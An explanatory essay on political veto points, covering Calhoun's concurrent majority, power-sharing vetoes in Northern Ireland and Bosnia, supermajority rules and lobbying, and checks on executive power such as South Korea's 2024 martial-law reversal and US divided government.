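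The case also shows that a suspensive veto can come close to a permanent one. The bill was a private member's bill, meaning one the government did not sponsor. The Hansard Society thinks such a bill would become law without the Lords' consent only in very unusual circumstances, because its supporters do not control the parliamentary timetable. By contrast, ministers with a secure majority can usually wait a year and try again.

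The Lords still have an absolute veto over any bill that would extend a parliament beyond five years. Only delaying such a bill would be poor protection, because once it passed, MPs could keep using the power they had given themselves, and voters would have lost their regular chance to remove them.

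## Which minorities do veto points protect?

A suspensive veto only delays a decision, so it helps people who may win the next vote but does little for a group that will lose that one too. Where voters divide by religion, language or region and rarely change sides, the smaller group can lose on every subject it cares about. Elections do not protect it, and a constitutional promise protects it only as far as the majority is willing to keep that promise. The strongest argument for an absolute veto is that such a group needs the power to block a decision outright.

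### Calhoun's mutual veto

John C. Calhoun, a slaveholder who represented South Carolina in the Senate and was vice president from 1825 to 1832, worked out this argument in the 1840s. In political writings collected in *Union and Liberty*, he distinguished two kinds of majority. A numerical majority is more than half of the people in the whole country. A concurrent majority requires the separate agreement of each major interest, which gives every interest a veto over the others.

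Calhoun thought interests were bound to clash because no government can tax and spend evenly. Even if everyone pays the same tax, the money goes to particular people and places, so some get back more than they paid and others less. The first group will want higher taxes and the second lower ones, and the larger group will win.

He doubted that anything short of a veto would protect the minority. He thought the majority party would read its powers under a written constitution broadly, and the minority could only protest. Separate departments of government would not restrain a majority that controlled all of them. He also didn't think the prospect of losing the next election would restrain the majority, because he expected a majority that might soon lose power to abuse it more.

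One objection is that vetoes can paralyze government. Calhoun replied that leaders who need each other's consent will compromise, because everyone suffers if government stops. The political scientist James Read, in Liberty Matters' *John C. Calhoun and the Merits of Minority Rights* (2021), finds Calhoun perceptive about permanent majorities but considers his remedy unworkable. Calhoun's reply holds only if a failure to agree hurts everyone. When a veto leaves an old law in force, the people whom that law favors have no reason to compromise.

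Read also asks why Calhoun saw white slaveholders as a minority in need of protection, but not the people they enslaved. Calhoun wanted a veto for each interest that government might injure, yet more than half of South Carolina's people were enslaved and had neither a veto nor a vote. In an 1837 speech, reprinted by Teaching American History as *Slavery a Positive Good*, he defended their enslavement as "a positive good." Keith Whittington, another contributor to Liberty Matters, describes the concurrent majority as Calhoun's procedural means of protecting slavery. That motive does not refute Calhoun's argument, but it does reveal a gap in it, because somebody has to decide which groups get a veto, and the weakest groups have the least say in that decision.

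### Vetoes in divided societies

The political scientist Arend Lijphart made a more respectable case for group vetoes as part of power-sharing, in which parties from rival communities govern together. He expected communities to use their vetoes sparingly, because each would fear retaliation and deadlock and would feel safer just having a veto (McCulloch 2017, *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems*).

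Belgium fits this prediction. If three-quarters of the members of a language group in parliament declare that a bill would gravely damage relations between Dutch and French speakers, they can set off an "alarm bell". According to *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025), this suspends the bill for 30 days while the cabinet, in which the two groups have equal numbers, looks for a solution both accept. If the cabinet finds none, the government will almost certainly have to resign. McCulloch reports that the groups had used the procedure only twice. The alarm bell may have deterred harmful bills, or Belgian politicians may have settled their disputes in other ways.

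Northern Ireland's politicians used their veto much more. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 followed a 30-year conflict between British unionists and Irish nationalists in which more than 3,500 people died. The agreement let any 30 of the new Assembly's 108 members sign a "petition of concern" against a measure. The measure then needed support from both communities, for example 60 percent of all votes and at least 40 percent in each bloc.

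Members filed 7 petitions before the Assembly's suspension in 2002, 33 between 2007 and 2011, and 118 between 2011 and 2016. These totals exaggerate the increase, because a petition can target a single amendment. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), the only party with enough members to file petitions alone, filed 46 against amendments to one welfare bill. McCulloch found that the 118 petitions covered 33 topics and judged about 70 percent of those topics, such as Irish-language schooling, vital to one of the communities. McCulloch classed another 12 percent as equality issues with no ethnic dimension and 18 percent as questionable, including cases where parties blocked investigations into their own members.

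McCulloch concludes that the veto can encourage moderation and did not paralyze the Northern Ireland Assembly, which passed only eight fewer laws than the Scottish Parliament over the same period. Communities may also refuse to sign a peace agreement that lacks a veto. But Northern Ireland's agreement also gave both sides seats in the government, so its record does not show how much the veto contributed.

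The veto could also hurt other minorities. In November 2015 the Assembly voted 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but the DUP blocked it with a petition, as JURIST's *Northern Ireland political party blocks passage of same-sex marriage law* (2015) reported. One DUP member told McCulloch that traditional marriage was a vital interest of most people in both communities, but that is a weak reason to use a veto meant to protect one community from the other. Same-sex couples had no veto of their own, and they got the right to marry from the British Parliament in 2019. The collapse of power-sharing in 2017 had given Parliament the opportunity to act, as the International Bar Association's *Northern Ireland* describes.

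In 2020 the parties agreed that a petition would need signatures from at least two parties and a written justification, followed by 14 days of consideration. Nobody filed one in the next two years. However, the Belfast human rights group CAJ (2023) reported growing use of a separate veto, which lets any three ministers require a government decision to win majorities of both unionists and nationalists. The largest party on either side can also bring down the government by walking out, as the DUP did in 2022. The Assembly did not function again until early 2024.

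*Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* proposes letting a group veto only if it can justify the veto with reasons everyone could accept, such as human rights. Bosnia offers some support for this idea, because a veto there that can end up before the Constitutional Court is used much less often than another that needs no justification. McCulloch counts nine cases that reached the court between 1996 and 2013. The court upheld the veto in four of them.

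But a strict test can fail to protect people who have good reason to be afraid. The article imagines a bill that would let local councils allocate public housing, in a place where councils once discriminated against one community. Human rights law protects access to housing but does not specify which level of government should allocate it, so that community could not veto the bill and would have to wait until the discrimination happened. Bosnia's system also repeats Calhoun's omission, because it gives the veto only to Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs and leaves out Jews, Roma and people who reject ethnic labels.

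### Three groups and a budget

The political scientist Anthony McGann argues that a veto protects only minorities that like the status quo, while majority rule gives every group a chance to join the next winning coalition.

Suppose three equal groups, A, B and C, are dividing a budget of 90, and any two of them can change the division. At first A gets 60, B gets 30 and C gets nothing. B and C can agree to take 45 each. A, now with nothing, can offer C 50 and keep 40. B can then offer A 50 and keep 40, which leaves C with nothing. No division is safe, because some group must be getting something and the other two can take it and split it. Any group can lose everything, but none has to stay with nothing for long. Groups that understand this may settle for 30 each.

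Now suppose all three must agree. If A starts with 60, B with 30 and C with nothing, the division can never change, because any gain for C would be a loss for A or B. C's veto doesn't help, because C has no share to protect. If the budget instead lapsed without an agreement and everyone got nothing, C could hold out for a fair share, as Calhoun expected. But most laws stay in force until someone repeals them, so the beneficiaries of an old law can usually keep their benefits by refusing to change it.

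A rule between a simple majority and unanimity can be worse for a small group than either. McGann gives an example with eight voters, three in each of two groups and two in the third. If each group votes together, the results are as follows.

| Votes required | Who can make a change | Position of the group of two |
|---|---|---|
| Five | Any two groups | Has as much bargaining power as the others |
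| Six | Only the two larger groups together | Nobody needs its votes |
| Seven or eight | All three groups together | Can block any change but needs both others to make one |

If six votes are required, the larger groups can divide the whole budget between themselves, and the smallest group cannot undo this. Requiring seven votes gives the smallest group a veto, but the veto does not help if the group already has nothing.

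McGann also proves, more generally, that requiring more votes never improves the worst outcome a voter could be unable to overturn, and may worsen it, because a stricter rule only removes coalitions that could have overturned it. People who don't know what position they will be in and want to guard against the worst should therefore choose majority rule. They cannot rely on a comfortable status quo, since new technology or changing customs can alter a law's effects even if its text stays the same.

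The theorem covers escaping from a bad position but not avoiding one. Majority rule makes it easiest for a group to recover its losses, but also easiest for others to impose them. A group that is content with what it has may reasonably care more about preventing losses, so the theorem does not settle the question for people who know their own position, as the parties to a peace agreement usually do.

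### When the same group always loses

McGann's argument depends on groups being willing to change partners. If A and B refuse to deal with C, C gets nothing under majority rule. The same is true if one group has more than half the votes and stays united. Northern Ireland had a parliament with majority rule from 1921 to 1972, and unionists won every election to it, so nationalists had no realistic hope of joining the next coalition.

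A veto is valuable to a permanent minority that has something to lose. If C starts with 20, its veto lets it keep 20. But if C starts with nothing, its veto can only block new burdens, and the other groups can veto changes that would improve its position.

McGann's best examples are the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries, where proportional representation usually leaves no party with a majority. Coalitions change over time, and a party out of power can offer another party generous terms in return for what it cares about most. Buchanan and Tullock noticed a similar protection in Congress. They thought a national referendum might deny Southern Democrats free radio time, but Congress never would, because the Southerners' supporters could trade votes on other issues to stop it. Such trades protect a group only if it has votes that others want.

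Formal protections may also fail to restrain a determined majority. Vermeule's *The Force of Majority Rule* revives the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen's view that a majority with a clear and lasting preference on a great national question will eventually get its way. On this view, protections for minorities work mainly when the majority is inattentive or unsure what it wants. A veto may therefore be least reliable when hostility to a minority is strongest.

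### Whom did American vetoes protect?

After the Civil War, Congress tried to protect four million newly freed Black Americans. President Andrew Johnson vetoed the Civil Rights Act of 1866, the Reconstruction Acts and a bill to continue the Freedmen's Bureau, an agency that helped formerly enslaved people. Congress overrode these vetoes, as Bunk's *The Founders Constructed Our Government to Foster Inaction* recounts. Republicans had the two-thirds majorities to do so while the former Confederate states had no members in Congress. If those states had been voting, the vetoes would have been much harder to override.

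Once Southern Democrats were back in the Senate, they used the filibuster for the same purpose. In the 1890s they blocked protections for Black voting rights, while the Supreme Court weakened the civil rights protections Congress had enacted. The House passed bills against lynching in 1922, 1937 and 1940, but the Senate passed none of them. In June 1964 senators voted 71 to 29 to end the filibuster against the Civil Rights Act.

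White Southerners were a minority in the country, and the filibuster protected their power over a weaker minority, Black Southerners, most of whom they had prevented from voting. The outcome fits Vermeule's account, since a determined national majority eventually won, but by then Black Southerners had waited more than 70 years since the first of these filibusters.

Maurer (2025), in *The Forgotten Safeguard*, defends Congress's procedural rules as a protection for minorities that a policy would heavily burden. Maurer thinks laws should face special obstacles if they anger the losers more than they please the winners, because anger is a usable sign of tyranny. The civil rights filibusters are a serious problem for this test, because a procedure that responds to legislators' anger won't protect people who have no legislators to represent them. Southern senators were intensely angry about the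 bills, but the Black Southerners whom the bills would have helped had almost no one in the Senate to express their anger.

Vetoes and courts have sometimes protected vulnerable groups. In 2006 the House voted 236 to 187 for a constitutional amendment against same-sex marriage, well short of the two-thirds it needed. A Senate motion to end debate received a 49 to 48 majority but needed 60 votes. Under simple-majority rule, Congress would have sent the amendment to the states. The status quo favored same-sex couples in this case, since Massachusetts already allowed them to marry.

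In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled that public schools could not force children to salute the flag. A few families of Jehovah's Witnesses had sued because the salute violated their beliefs. The Witnesses were far too few to block a bill in any legislature. A court can protect a group that has no political power if its judges are willing, while a filibuster protects only groups that can find 41 senators to support them.

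These cases show that both institutions can help, but not that they usually do. Dahl argued that Americans had used the filibuster, equal representation in the Senate and judicial review far more often to obstruct fundamental rights than to protect them. He also saw no evidence that rights were safer in the United States than in European democracies with fewer checks.

### Protecting rights without protecting privilege

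Schwartzberg, in *Counting the Many*, calls a supermajority rule a "blunt instrument" because any minority with enough votes can use it to block change, whether that minority is vulnerable or powerful. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equal rights regardless of sex, won more than two-thirds of Congress and the approval of 35 states. It needed 38, and would have reached that number with seven more votes across three state senates. In California, by contrast, 52.3 percent of voters were enough to amend the state constitution in 2008 to ban same-sex marriage.

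A 60 percent threshold would have defeated the California ban, but Schwartzberg warns minorities against relying on such thresholds, because they can just as easily block an extension of rights. Schwartzberg also argues that giving some citizens' votes more weight than others' fails to respect their judgment equally. Schwartzberg allows a few exceptions, such as juries and a small set of civil and political rights, and favors procedures that make majorities deliberate over time. Those procedures would help against a hasty majority, but less against one that still wants to harm a minority after careful deliberation.

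Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) take a more selective approach in *When Should the Majority Rule?*. They would put individual liberties and the democratic process beyond the reach of ordinary majorities, so that a government could not abolish free speech or rig the next election, but would let majorities win elections and pass ordinary laws. They therefore support bills of rights, independent courts and demanding rules for constitutional amendments, but oppose the Senate filibuster, which can block almost any bill, including one that would protect the right to vote.

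The political scientist Barry Weingast thinks some protection for powerful minorities is also necessary, because they may otherwise destroy democracy. Chilean landowners who feared for their property under an elected socialist government supported the military coup of 1973. Levitsky and Ziblatt accept that such protections can help a country through its transition to democracy but doubt that established democracies still need them. They point to Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden, which have single-chamber parliaments and remain stable and free. These are rich countries, and Levitsky and Ziblatt also argue that economic development makes losing an election less frightening. Their examples are therefore better evidence against the filibuster than against giving each community in Northern Ireland a veto in 1998.

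People will also disagree about which interests count as rights. In the early twentieth century, the Supreme Court struck down laws on child labor, wages and working hours. Levitsky and Ziblatt see this as the Court denying the majority control over ordinary legislation, but employers claimed that the laws violated their liberty. Limiting vetoes to fundamental rights makes them harder to abuse, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever defines those rights.

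McGinnis and Rappaport defend the Constitution's supermajority rules against the objection that those rules protected slaveholders and excluded their victims. They agree that excluding Black Americans and women was a grave defect in how the country adopted its Constitution, but they blame the exclusion rather than the requirement of broad agreement, and they argue that later amendments largely corrected it. A supermajority drawn from the whole population would indeed have been very different from one drawn mostly from white men.

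The answer is less convincing about how the correction happened. Congress approved the Fourteenth Amendment, which promised equal protection of the laws, without members from most of the former Confederacy, and then required most of those states to ratify it before they could return. The amendment therefore did not result from broad agreement, and Southern states evaded it for decades. The Nineteenth Amendment, which gave women the vote nationwide in 1920, is a better example because it passed by the normal procedure. But women, many of whom still could not vote, had to persuade two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the states, while their opponents needed only a minority to block it.

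## Do more veto points weaken special interests or strengthen them?

A minority with a veto may be an industry that wants a favor from the government. Defenders of veto points say such groups get fewer favors when more people have to agree to each law. This is often true when a group needs a new law, but veto points can help a group keep a law it already has.

### How a small group beats a large one

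Suppose a subsidy gives 100 companies $1 million each and costs 100 million taxpayers $1.50 each. The country loses $50 million overall, but the subsidy may still pass because each company has good reason to hire a lobbyist, while no taxpayer would spend an hour fighting over $1.50. The economist Mancur Olson described this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

In an essay for the Hoover Institution, McGinnis and Rappaport add that special interests almost always push for more spending. A company that defeated another industry's subsidy would save only its own small share of the taxes, so it does better to seek a subsidy for itself. Most people might gain if every group gave up its subsidies, but no group gains by going first. Their paper *Supermajority Rules as a Constitutional Solution* calls this a prisoner's dilemma.

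Veto points raise the price of a favor because a lobby must win over more bodies to get it. Suppose a lobby must spend 40 to win over one body and 30 to win over a second. A favor worth 60 to the lobby is worth buying if only the first body has to agree, but not if both do. A bill that the public wants should cost its supporters less, because legislators can win votes by backing it.

A higher price deters a lobby only if the price comes close to what the favor is worth. *Inside the West Wing* (2022) discusses Tullock's puzzle, which is that interest groups spend very little on lobbying compared with what is at stake. If a favor worth 60 costs 2, tripling the price will not deter anyone. But lobbying budgets may be a poor guide to how hard favors are to get. In the paper's model, lobbying spending is low because the government chooses its battles and makes deals with interest groups.

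### A two-thirds rule for spending

McGinnis and Rappaport proposed amending the Constitution so that Congress would need a two-thirds vote to create a new entitlement (a benefit that continues without a yearly vote) or to set total other spending above 90 percent of the previous year's. If every spending bill needed two-thirds, a minority could threaten to shut down the government unless it got more money. Under the 90 percent rule, a simple majority could keep the government open.

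They expected the rule to reduce spending and to improve it, because good programs tend to be more popular than bad ones. They compared a lobby's influence to control of extra seats in the legislature. Suppose 20 of 100 legislators always vote as a lobby wishes. Under simple majority rule, a bill the lobby wants needs only 31 of the other 80 votes. If passage requires 61 votes, the bill needs 41 of the other 80, a majority of the independent legislators.

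But popularity is an imperfect test. McGinnis and Rappaport count the elderly among the strongest special interests because so many of them vote, and a program with that many supporters might well win a two-thirds vote. Their rule would also leave existing entitlements in place, including Social Security and Medicare, which they regard as the main source of future overspending.

Baker and Dinkin (1999), in *Getting from Here to There*, agreed that interest groups obtain wasteful spending but thought the amendment would do little to reduce the total cost of their favors, because the groups would seek regulations, import quotas or tax breaks instead. A manufacturer that lost its subsidy could ask for a minimum price and limits on imports, or for a licensing rule that kept out competitors.

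McGinnis and Rappaport had expected some of this, but they thought regulation was harder to obtain because its costs often fall on people who can fight back. If Congress tried to make supermarkets give discounts to the elderly, for example, the supermarkets would lobby against it. Baker and Dinkin replied that a favor's form matters less than who asks for it. Farmers can say that a subsidy or a favorable regulation preserves a traditional way of life. Both sides relied on examples rather than data. Baker and Dinkin seem right about import quotas, since the consumers who pay for them are as scattered as taxpayers, while McGinnis and Rappaport seem right about regulations that burden a single industry.

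Baker and Dinkin wanted a supermajority rule for all federal laws. In *Still a Solution* (1999), McGinnis and Rappaport answered that this would also obstruct deregulation. If most regulations serve special interests, as Baker and Dinkin believed, a rule that makes them harder to repeal would protect those interests. Exempting deregulation would not solve the problem, because nearly every law that deregulates an industry also imposes some new obligations.

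Baker and Dinkin also doubted that the states would ratify the spending amendment. In 1995 the federal budget transferred an average of $356 to each resident of the ten smallest states and took $446 from each resident of the ten largest. Thirty-two states had more senators than their populations would justify, and any 13 states can block an amendment. If Baker and Dinkin are right, the supermajority needed to amend the Constitution protects the spending that the amendment was meant to limit. McGinnis and Rappaport, by contrast, thought the amendment process would restrain special interests and so make their proposal easier to adopt.

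### When a group already has the law it wants

A lobby that wants to keep an existing law needs only one body to reject a change. In the earlier example, winning over all three bodies costs 90. If persuading a body to vote no costs as much as persuading it to vote yes, blocking a bill costs only 20, the price of the cheapest body. Adding another body raises the cost of passing a law and may lower the cost of blocking one. The Swiss doctors had this advantage when they fought national health insurance.

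A supermajority rule has a similar effect. If the lobby's 20 legislators oppose a bill, its supporters need 51 of the other 80 votes under simple majority rule, or 64 percent. If the bill needs 61 votes to pass, they must win 76 percent. The rule that cancels the lobby's advantage in passing bills therefore increases its advantage in blocking them. As Baker and Dinkin note, McGinnis and Rappaport acknowledged that supermajority rules for regulation would often strengthen special interests, for instance when companies resist limits on pollution.

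### Paying for consent

Anyone whose consent is necessary can ask for something in return. Myerson and Diermeier (1999), in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, model a lobby that buys votes in a legislature. If the lobby has to win over two chambers, the chamber that is harder to win over can demand a larger share of what the lobby is willing to pay. Each chamber therefore has a reason to create obstacles of its own, such as powerful committees or supermajority rules. On this account, a second chamber or a presidential veto can lead to further veto points.

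The public may pay for these bargains, for example when a legislator demands a project at home in return for a vote. The legal scholar Elizabeth Garrett warned that a supermajority rule could increase wasteful spending, since leaders would have to buy more votes. McGinnis and Rappaport thought this unlikely, because it would be hard to assemble a larger coalition that wanted to spend more than the existing majority did.

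A second chamber may also reduce legislators' bargaining power against a lobby and make them less accountable to voters when time is short, according to Facchini and Testa's *Reforming Legislatures* (2009). When Nebraska chose a single chamber in 1934, critics feared that the legislature would become a lobbyist's paradise, but rankings from the 2000s placed Nebraska among the least corrupt states. One state is too little evidence that single chambers resist lobbying better, but it does show that a second chamber is not essential for resisting it.

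Reformers may also have to pay the people who benefit from an old law. In *How Reform Happens*, Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer (2026) model a reformer who can compensate some of the people who would lose from the reform before it reaches a series of veto points. The reform is more likely to fail at each veto point if more of these people remain uncompensated, so more veto points give the reformer a reason to compensate more of them.

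Suppose the losers' combined losses equal half of the reform's net benefit, and each veto point would reject the reform half the time if the losers got no compensation. If each dollar of compensation costs the public two dollars, going from one veto point to three raises the share of losers the reformer compensates from 55 to 91 percent and the reform's chance of passing from 77 to 88 percent. If each dollar of compensation costs four dollars, the share rises from 24 to 46 percent, but the chance of passing falls from 62 to 39 percent. In both cases, the added veto points lead the reformer to compensate more of the old law's beneficiaries.

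Djankov and colleagues also collected 3,590 attempts to reform business regulation in 189 countries between 2005 and 2022. In rich countries, 95 percent of technological reforms, such as letting companies file taxes online, succeeded, compared with 80 percent of reforms that needed a new law. One would expect this gap if veto points matter, but reforms that need new laws may also be more controversial. The high success rates count against Olson's later claim that interest groups gradually paralyze rich, stable countries. But the data exclude reforms that officials never proposed because they expected a lobby to stop them, and a reform counts as a success even if it failed several times first.

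### Why a lasting favor is worth more

In *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective* (1975), the economist William Landes and the legal scholar Richard Posner argued that an interest group will pay little for a law that the next legislature can easily undo, and more for one that is hard to repeal. Slow legislative procedures make laws last longer, and so do independent judges who enforce them as the original legislature intended. Critics dispute their account of the courts, but the point about procedures does not depend on it.

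Suppose a favor brings a lobby 10 at the start of each year until the legislature repeals it, and the interest rate is 5 percent. If the chance of repeal is 20 percent a year, the favor is worth 42. If it costs 30 to obtain, the lobby gains 12. Suppose an extra veto point doubles the cost to 60 but reduces the yearly chance of repeal to 2 percent. The favor is then worth 150, and the lobby gains 90. The extra veto point would leave the lobby worse off only if it raised the cost above 138.

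Laws that serve the public also become more valuable if they last, and a group that a lasting law would hurt has more reason to fight it before it passes. Durability therefore helps special interests most when the people harmed by a favor are too scattered to resist it.

### Half-finished reform after communism

The former communist countries provide evidence that veto points can sometimes help reform. In *Winners Take All*, Hellman argued that the main obstacle to reform was often the early winners, who profited from the distortions that partial reform left behind, rather than the workers and companies that lost from the move to a market economy. For instance, if a government freed exports but kept domestic prices low, a well-connected company could buy cheaply at home and sell at the world price, so it would want reform to stop there.

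Gehlbach and Malesky (2010), in *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform*, show formally that additional veto players can weaken groups that want inefficient reforms of this kind. Additional veto players can also make completed reforms harder to reverse. Data from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union supported their theory.

An earlier version, *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform* (2007), covers 24 countries with 282 yearly observations. Gehlbach and Malesky measured reform with an index from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, rescaled so that 0 meant an unreformed socialist economy and 100 a completed transition. Their measure of veto players counted institutions outside the executive and took account of which parties controlled them. They estimated how the index's yearly change depended on the number of veto players and how far reform had already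 gone. Most of their analyses also controlled for other differences between countries, such as wealth and distance from the West.

Near the bottom of the index, a one-standard-deviation increase in veto players was associated with about 2 extra points of change per year, compared with an average yearly change of 3.8 points. The effect turned negative somewhere between 43 and 51 on the index. At 80, the estimates imply that the same increase reduced yearly change by roughly 1 to 1.5 points.

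The turning point also varied with the type of reform. It was about 72 for trade reform and 83 for the privatization of small businesses, both of which met less resistance. It was about 40 for restructuring state enterprises and 44 for reforming banks.

These numbers do not prove that veto players helped by restraining special interests. In 2007 Gehlbach and Malesky explained the same pattern differently, arguing that an extra veto player, such as a strong parliament, often wanted more reform than the president and could propose it. At first nearly everyone wanted to move away from socialism, but later they disagreed about what to do next. The index also measured the size of each change but not its direction, so reversals counted as movement.

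Still, the change of sign fits Hellman's account. At first, companies that wanted partial reform needed governments to adopt it, and more veto players could make that harder. Once partial reform was in place, the same companies were defending the status quo, and a veto could help them keep it.

### State limits on taxes

Several US states require a supermajority to raise taxes. Knight (2000), in *Supermajority voting requirements for tax increases*, found that these rules limited taxes. Their effect is difficult to measure because a state's attitude toward taxes influences both its tax rates and whether it adopts such a rule. In Knight's model, legislatures controlled by a party that favors taxes adopt the rule to limit that party's control over the agenda, so a simple comparison of states would underestimate the rule's effect.

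Supporters and opponents have nevertheless relied on simple comparisons. A 1990s Cato Institute article reported that ten states had raised their top income tax rate since 1990, none of them among the 13 with supermajority rules. But the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Six reasons why supermajority requirements to raise taxes are a bad idea* found almost no difference in total taxes since 1980, which ranged from 9.7 to 10.8 percent of personal income in seven states with strict rules and from 9.7 to 10.9 percent in states without broad constitutional rules. Knight's point about which states adopt the rules weakens both comparisons.

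Legislators may also find ways around supermajority tax rules. *How Do US States Navigate Supermajority Tax Rules Over Time?*, a research summary from PoliSciData, reports that the rules restrain tax increases at first but that the effect fades after about a decade. Arkansas adopted the first such rule, which covered only taxes that existed in 1934. The state's sales tax came later, and legislators raised sales and use taxes six times but did not raise the income tax until 1971, according to Tax Notes.

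None of these figures measures the influence of special interests, since low taxes can mean fewer favors or fewer useful services. The rules can even protect favors. McGinnis and Rappaport warned against requiring a supermajority for every law that raises revenue, because closing a tax break raises revenue too. Under such a rule, a simple majority could give an industry a tax break, but only a supermajority could take it away.

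### New favors and old ones

Whether another veto point would weaken a special interest therefore depends on what happens if no law passes. A group whose subsidy needs approval every year has to get past every veto point each time, but a group with a permanent tax break or a license that keeps out competitors needs only one of them to block a change. The same is true of a company that profits from the absence of regulation, as some AI developers may.

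An expiry date can move a group from the second position to the first. In the earlier example, the extra veto point made the favor worth 150 to the lobby, at a cost of 60. If the favor lapsed after five years, it would be worth only about 44, so the lobby would have no reason to buy it. But laws that serve the public would lapse too, and their opponents would then need only one veto to block renewal.

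## Do veto points stop a ruler from taking all power?

The political scientist Lisa Miller argues in an essay for Boston Review (2025) that veto points have made tyranny more likely in the United States, though their defenders credit them with preventing it. In her account, veto points let wealthy minorities block measures that most people want, such as universal health care and a higher minimum wage. Voters conclude that the system works for elites, and some of them turn to a politician who promises to push it aside. Miller thinks President Trump exploited this frustration without doing anything to reduce the power of the wealthy.

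In a reply, also in Boston Review, the law professor Aziz Huq describes how elected leaders usually dismantle a democracy. They gather power in the executive, disarm the courts and the legislature, and then tilt elections so the opposition can compete but has little chance of winning. According to Huq, only an independent check on the executive, such as a court or an election authority, has ever slowed or stopped this process. He also doubts that veto points can explain much of the present crisis, because the United States had them in the 1930s and 1960s too, when Congress passed many of the laws that Miller admires.

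Miller answers in Boston Review that those laws needed extraordinary majorities. Franklin Roosevelt won his presidential elections by an average of 14.9 percentage points and Lyndon Johnson won his by 22.6, and under both, Democrats held at least 57 percent of the seats in each chamber. Miller also counts the Electoral College among the checks that obstruct the public, though it is not a veto point, because it is a way of choosing a president and does not let anyone stop a decision. It made Trump president in 2016 although he had lost the popular vote. He won the popular vote in 2024 by 1.5 points.

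Miller and Huq are partly talking about different checks. Most of Miller's examples are vetoes over legislation, while Huq mainly defends powers over the executive, such as court orders and congressional investigations. A country could make laws easier to pass and still have strong courts and an independent election authority. Miller agrees that arbitrary power needs checks, and Huq agrees that the difficulty of passing progressive laws is a concern. They disagree about whether blocking legislation helps bring to power the rulers whom courts and legislatures then have to restrain.

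### Martial law in South Korea

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. Heavily armed soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly, but lawmakers broke through and voted to repeal the measure, and Yoon's cabinet had to lift it within hours (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year prison sentence for offenses connected with the declaration. Yoon had also received a life sentence for rebellion, which he was appealing.

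Yoon was required to let his cabinet deliberate before he declared martial law, but this safeguard failed. He called 11 members to his office, and several later testified that he simply told them what he had decided. A court found that he had violated the rights of nine other members by calling them too late or not at all. Even a proper meeting could not have stopped him, because the Korean cabinet advises the president and has no veto.

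The Assembly could stop Yoon because the constitution obliges the president to end martial law when a majority of the Assembly's members demands it. Of the 300 members, 190 reached the chamber, and all of them voted to demand it. Yoon could neither veto their decision nor dissolve the Assembly.

Other constitutions let the ruler get around the legislature. In Germany's Weimar Republic, the democracy that preceded Hitler, parliament could also cancel emergency decrees. When it canceled one in July 1930, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved parliament and the government issued the decree again. In the United States, Congress voted in 2019 to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and 248 House members voted to override him, which was short of the two-thirds needed. A legislature is a much stronger check on rule by decree if a simple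 majority can end the decree and the ruler cannot refuse.

Legal powers were not enough in Seoul either. The Constitutional Court found that the Assembly was able to vote partly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. The safeguard of reluctant soldiers and police would disappear if AI systems did their work.

The Korean case gives some support to both sides of the American argument. Opposition parties controlled the Assembly, and Yoon said he declared martial law because they had paralyzed his government by impeaching officials and cutting his budget. The deadlock gave him a motive, or at least an excuse. If his own party had controlled the Assembly, he would have had less reason to declare martial law, but the Assembly would also have been less likely to end it.

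### When one party holds every branch

Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress from January 2025. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) describes the start of Trump's second term as "largely unrestrained". Courts did more than Congress to restrain him. Huq writes that in the first hundred days judges slowed unlawful seizures of immigrants and citizens and were pivotal in preventing the White House from unlawfully withholding money from states and universities. In June 2025 the Supreme Court limited judges' power to block a policy nationwide. But in February 2026 it ruled six to three that an emergency-powers law did not allow Trump to impose tariffs.

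The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes explained why a Congress in this position would do so little in their 2006 article "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", which NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* summarizes. Madison expected the members of each branch to defend its power, and did not foresee how parties would change their motives. Legislators usually gain more from their party's success than from a powerful Congress, so they have little reason to obstruct a president of their own party. A single party has controlled the government more often than not since 1832. In Tsebelis's terms, a chamber that wants the same things as the president is a veto player that adds no constraint.

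Levinson and Pildes don't expect courts to restrain a president when Congress doesn't. Judges generally uphold what a president does if Congress has authorized it or silently accepted it. In 2004, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress's authorization of military force after the attacks of September 11, 2001, was enough to justify military detentions. Levinson and Pildes conclude that strongly independent judicial review "may be possible only when least necessary."

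Three confrontations between Congress and presidents fit this account: Watergate, the Church Committee's inquiry into the intelligence agencies in the 1970s and the Iran-Contra investigation in the 1980s. All three took place while the president's opponents controlled at least part of Congress. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* argues that they would not have happened if one party had held both branches.

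But there are exceptions. Huq praises the Republican-controlled Senate for investigating Trump's relations with Russia during his first term. Three of the six justices who ruled against Trump's tariffs were Republican appointees. In Korea, 18 of the 190 votes against martial law came from Yoon's own party. Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, argues that scholars who focus on fights between parties underestimate the fights within them. Levinson and Pildes are probably right about what usually happens, but a president's party can still break with a president who goes far enough or whose policies divide it.

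The American midterm elections of November 2026 will test their theory further. Democrats won both chambers, and Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026) estimates that they took about 255 of the 435 House seats. Their leaders promised major corruption investigations, according to PBS News' *After taking control of Congress, Democrats vow major probes* (2026). CBS News' *What Trump's final 2 years in office will look like* (2026) predicts that Trump will struggle to get nominees confirmed. Congress will have the same constitutional powers in January 2027 as it had two years earlier, so if it starts using them, the change of party is the obvious explanation.

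Democrats will still be short of the 290 House votes needed to override a veto, if every member votes, and of the 67 Senate votes needed to remove a president. Their victory also means the United States has not reached the last stage of the process Huq describes, in which the opposition has little chance of winning.

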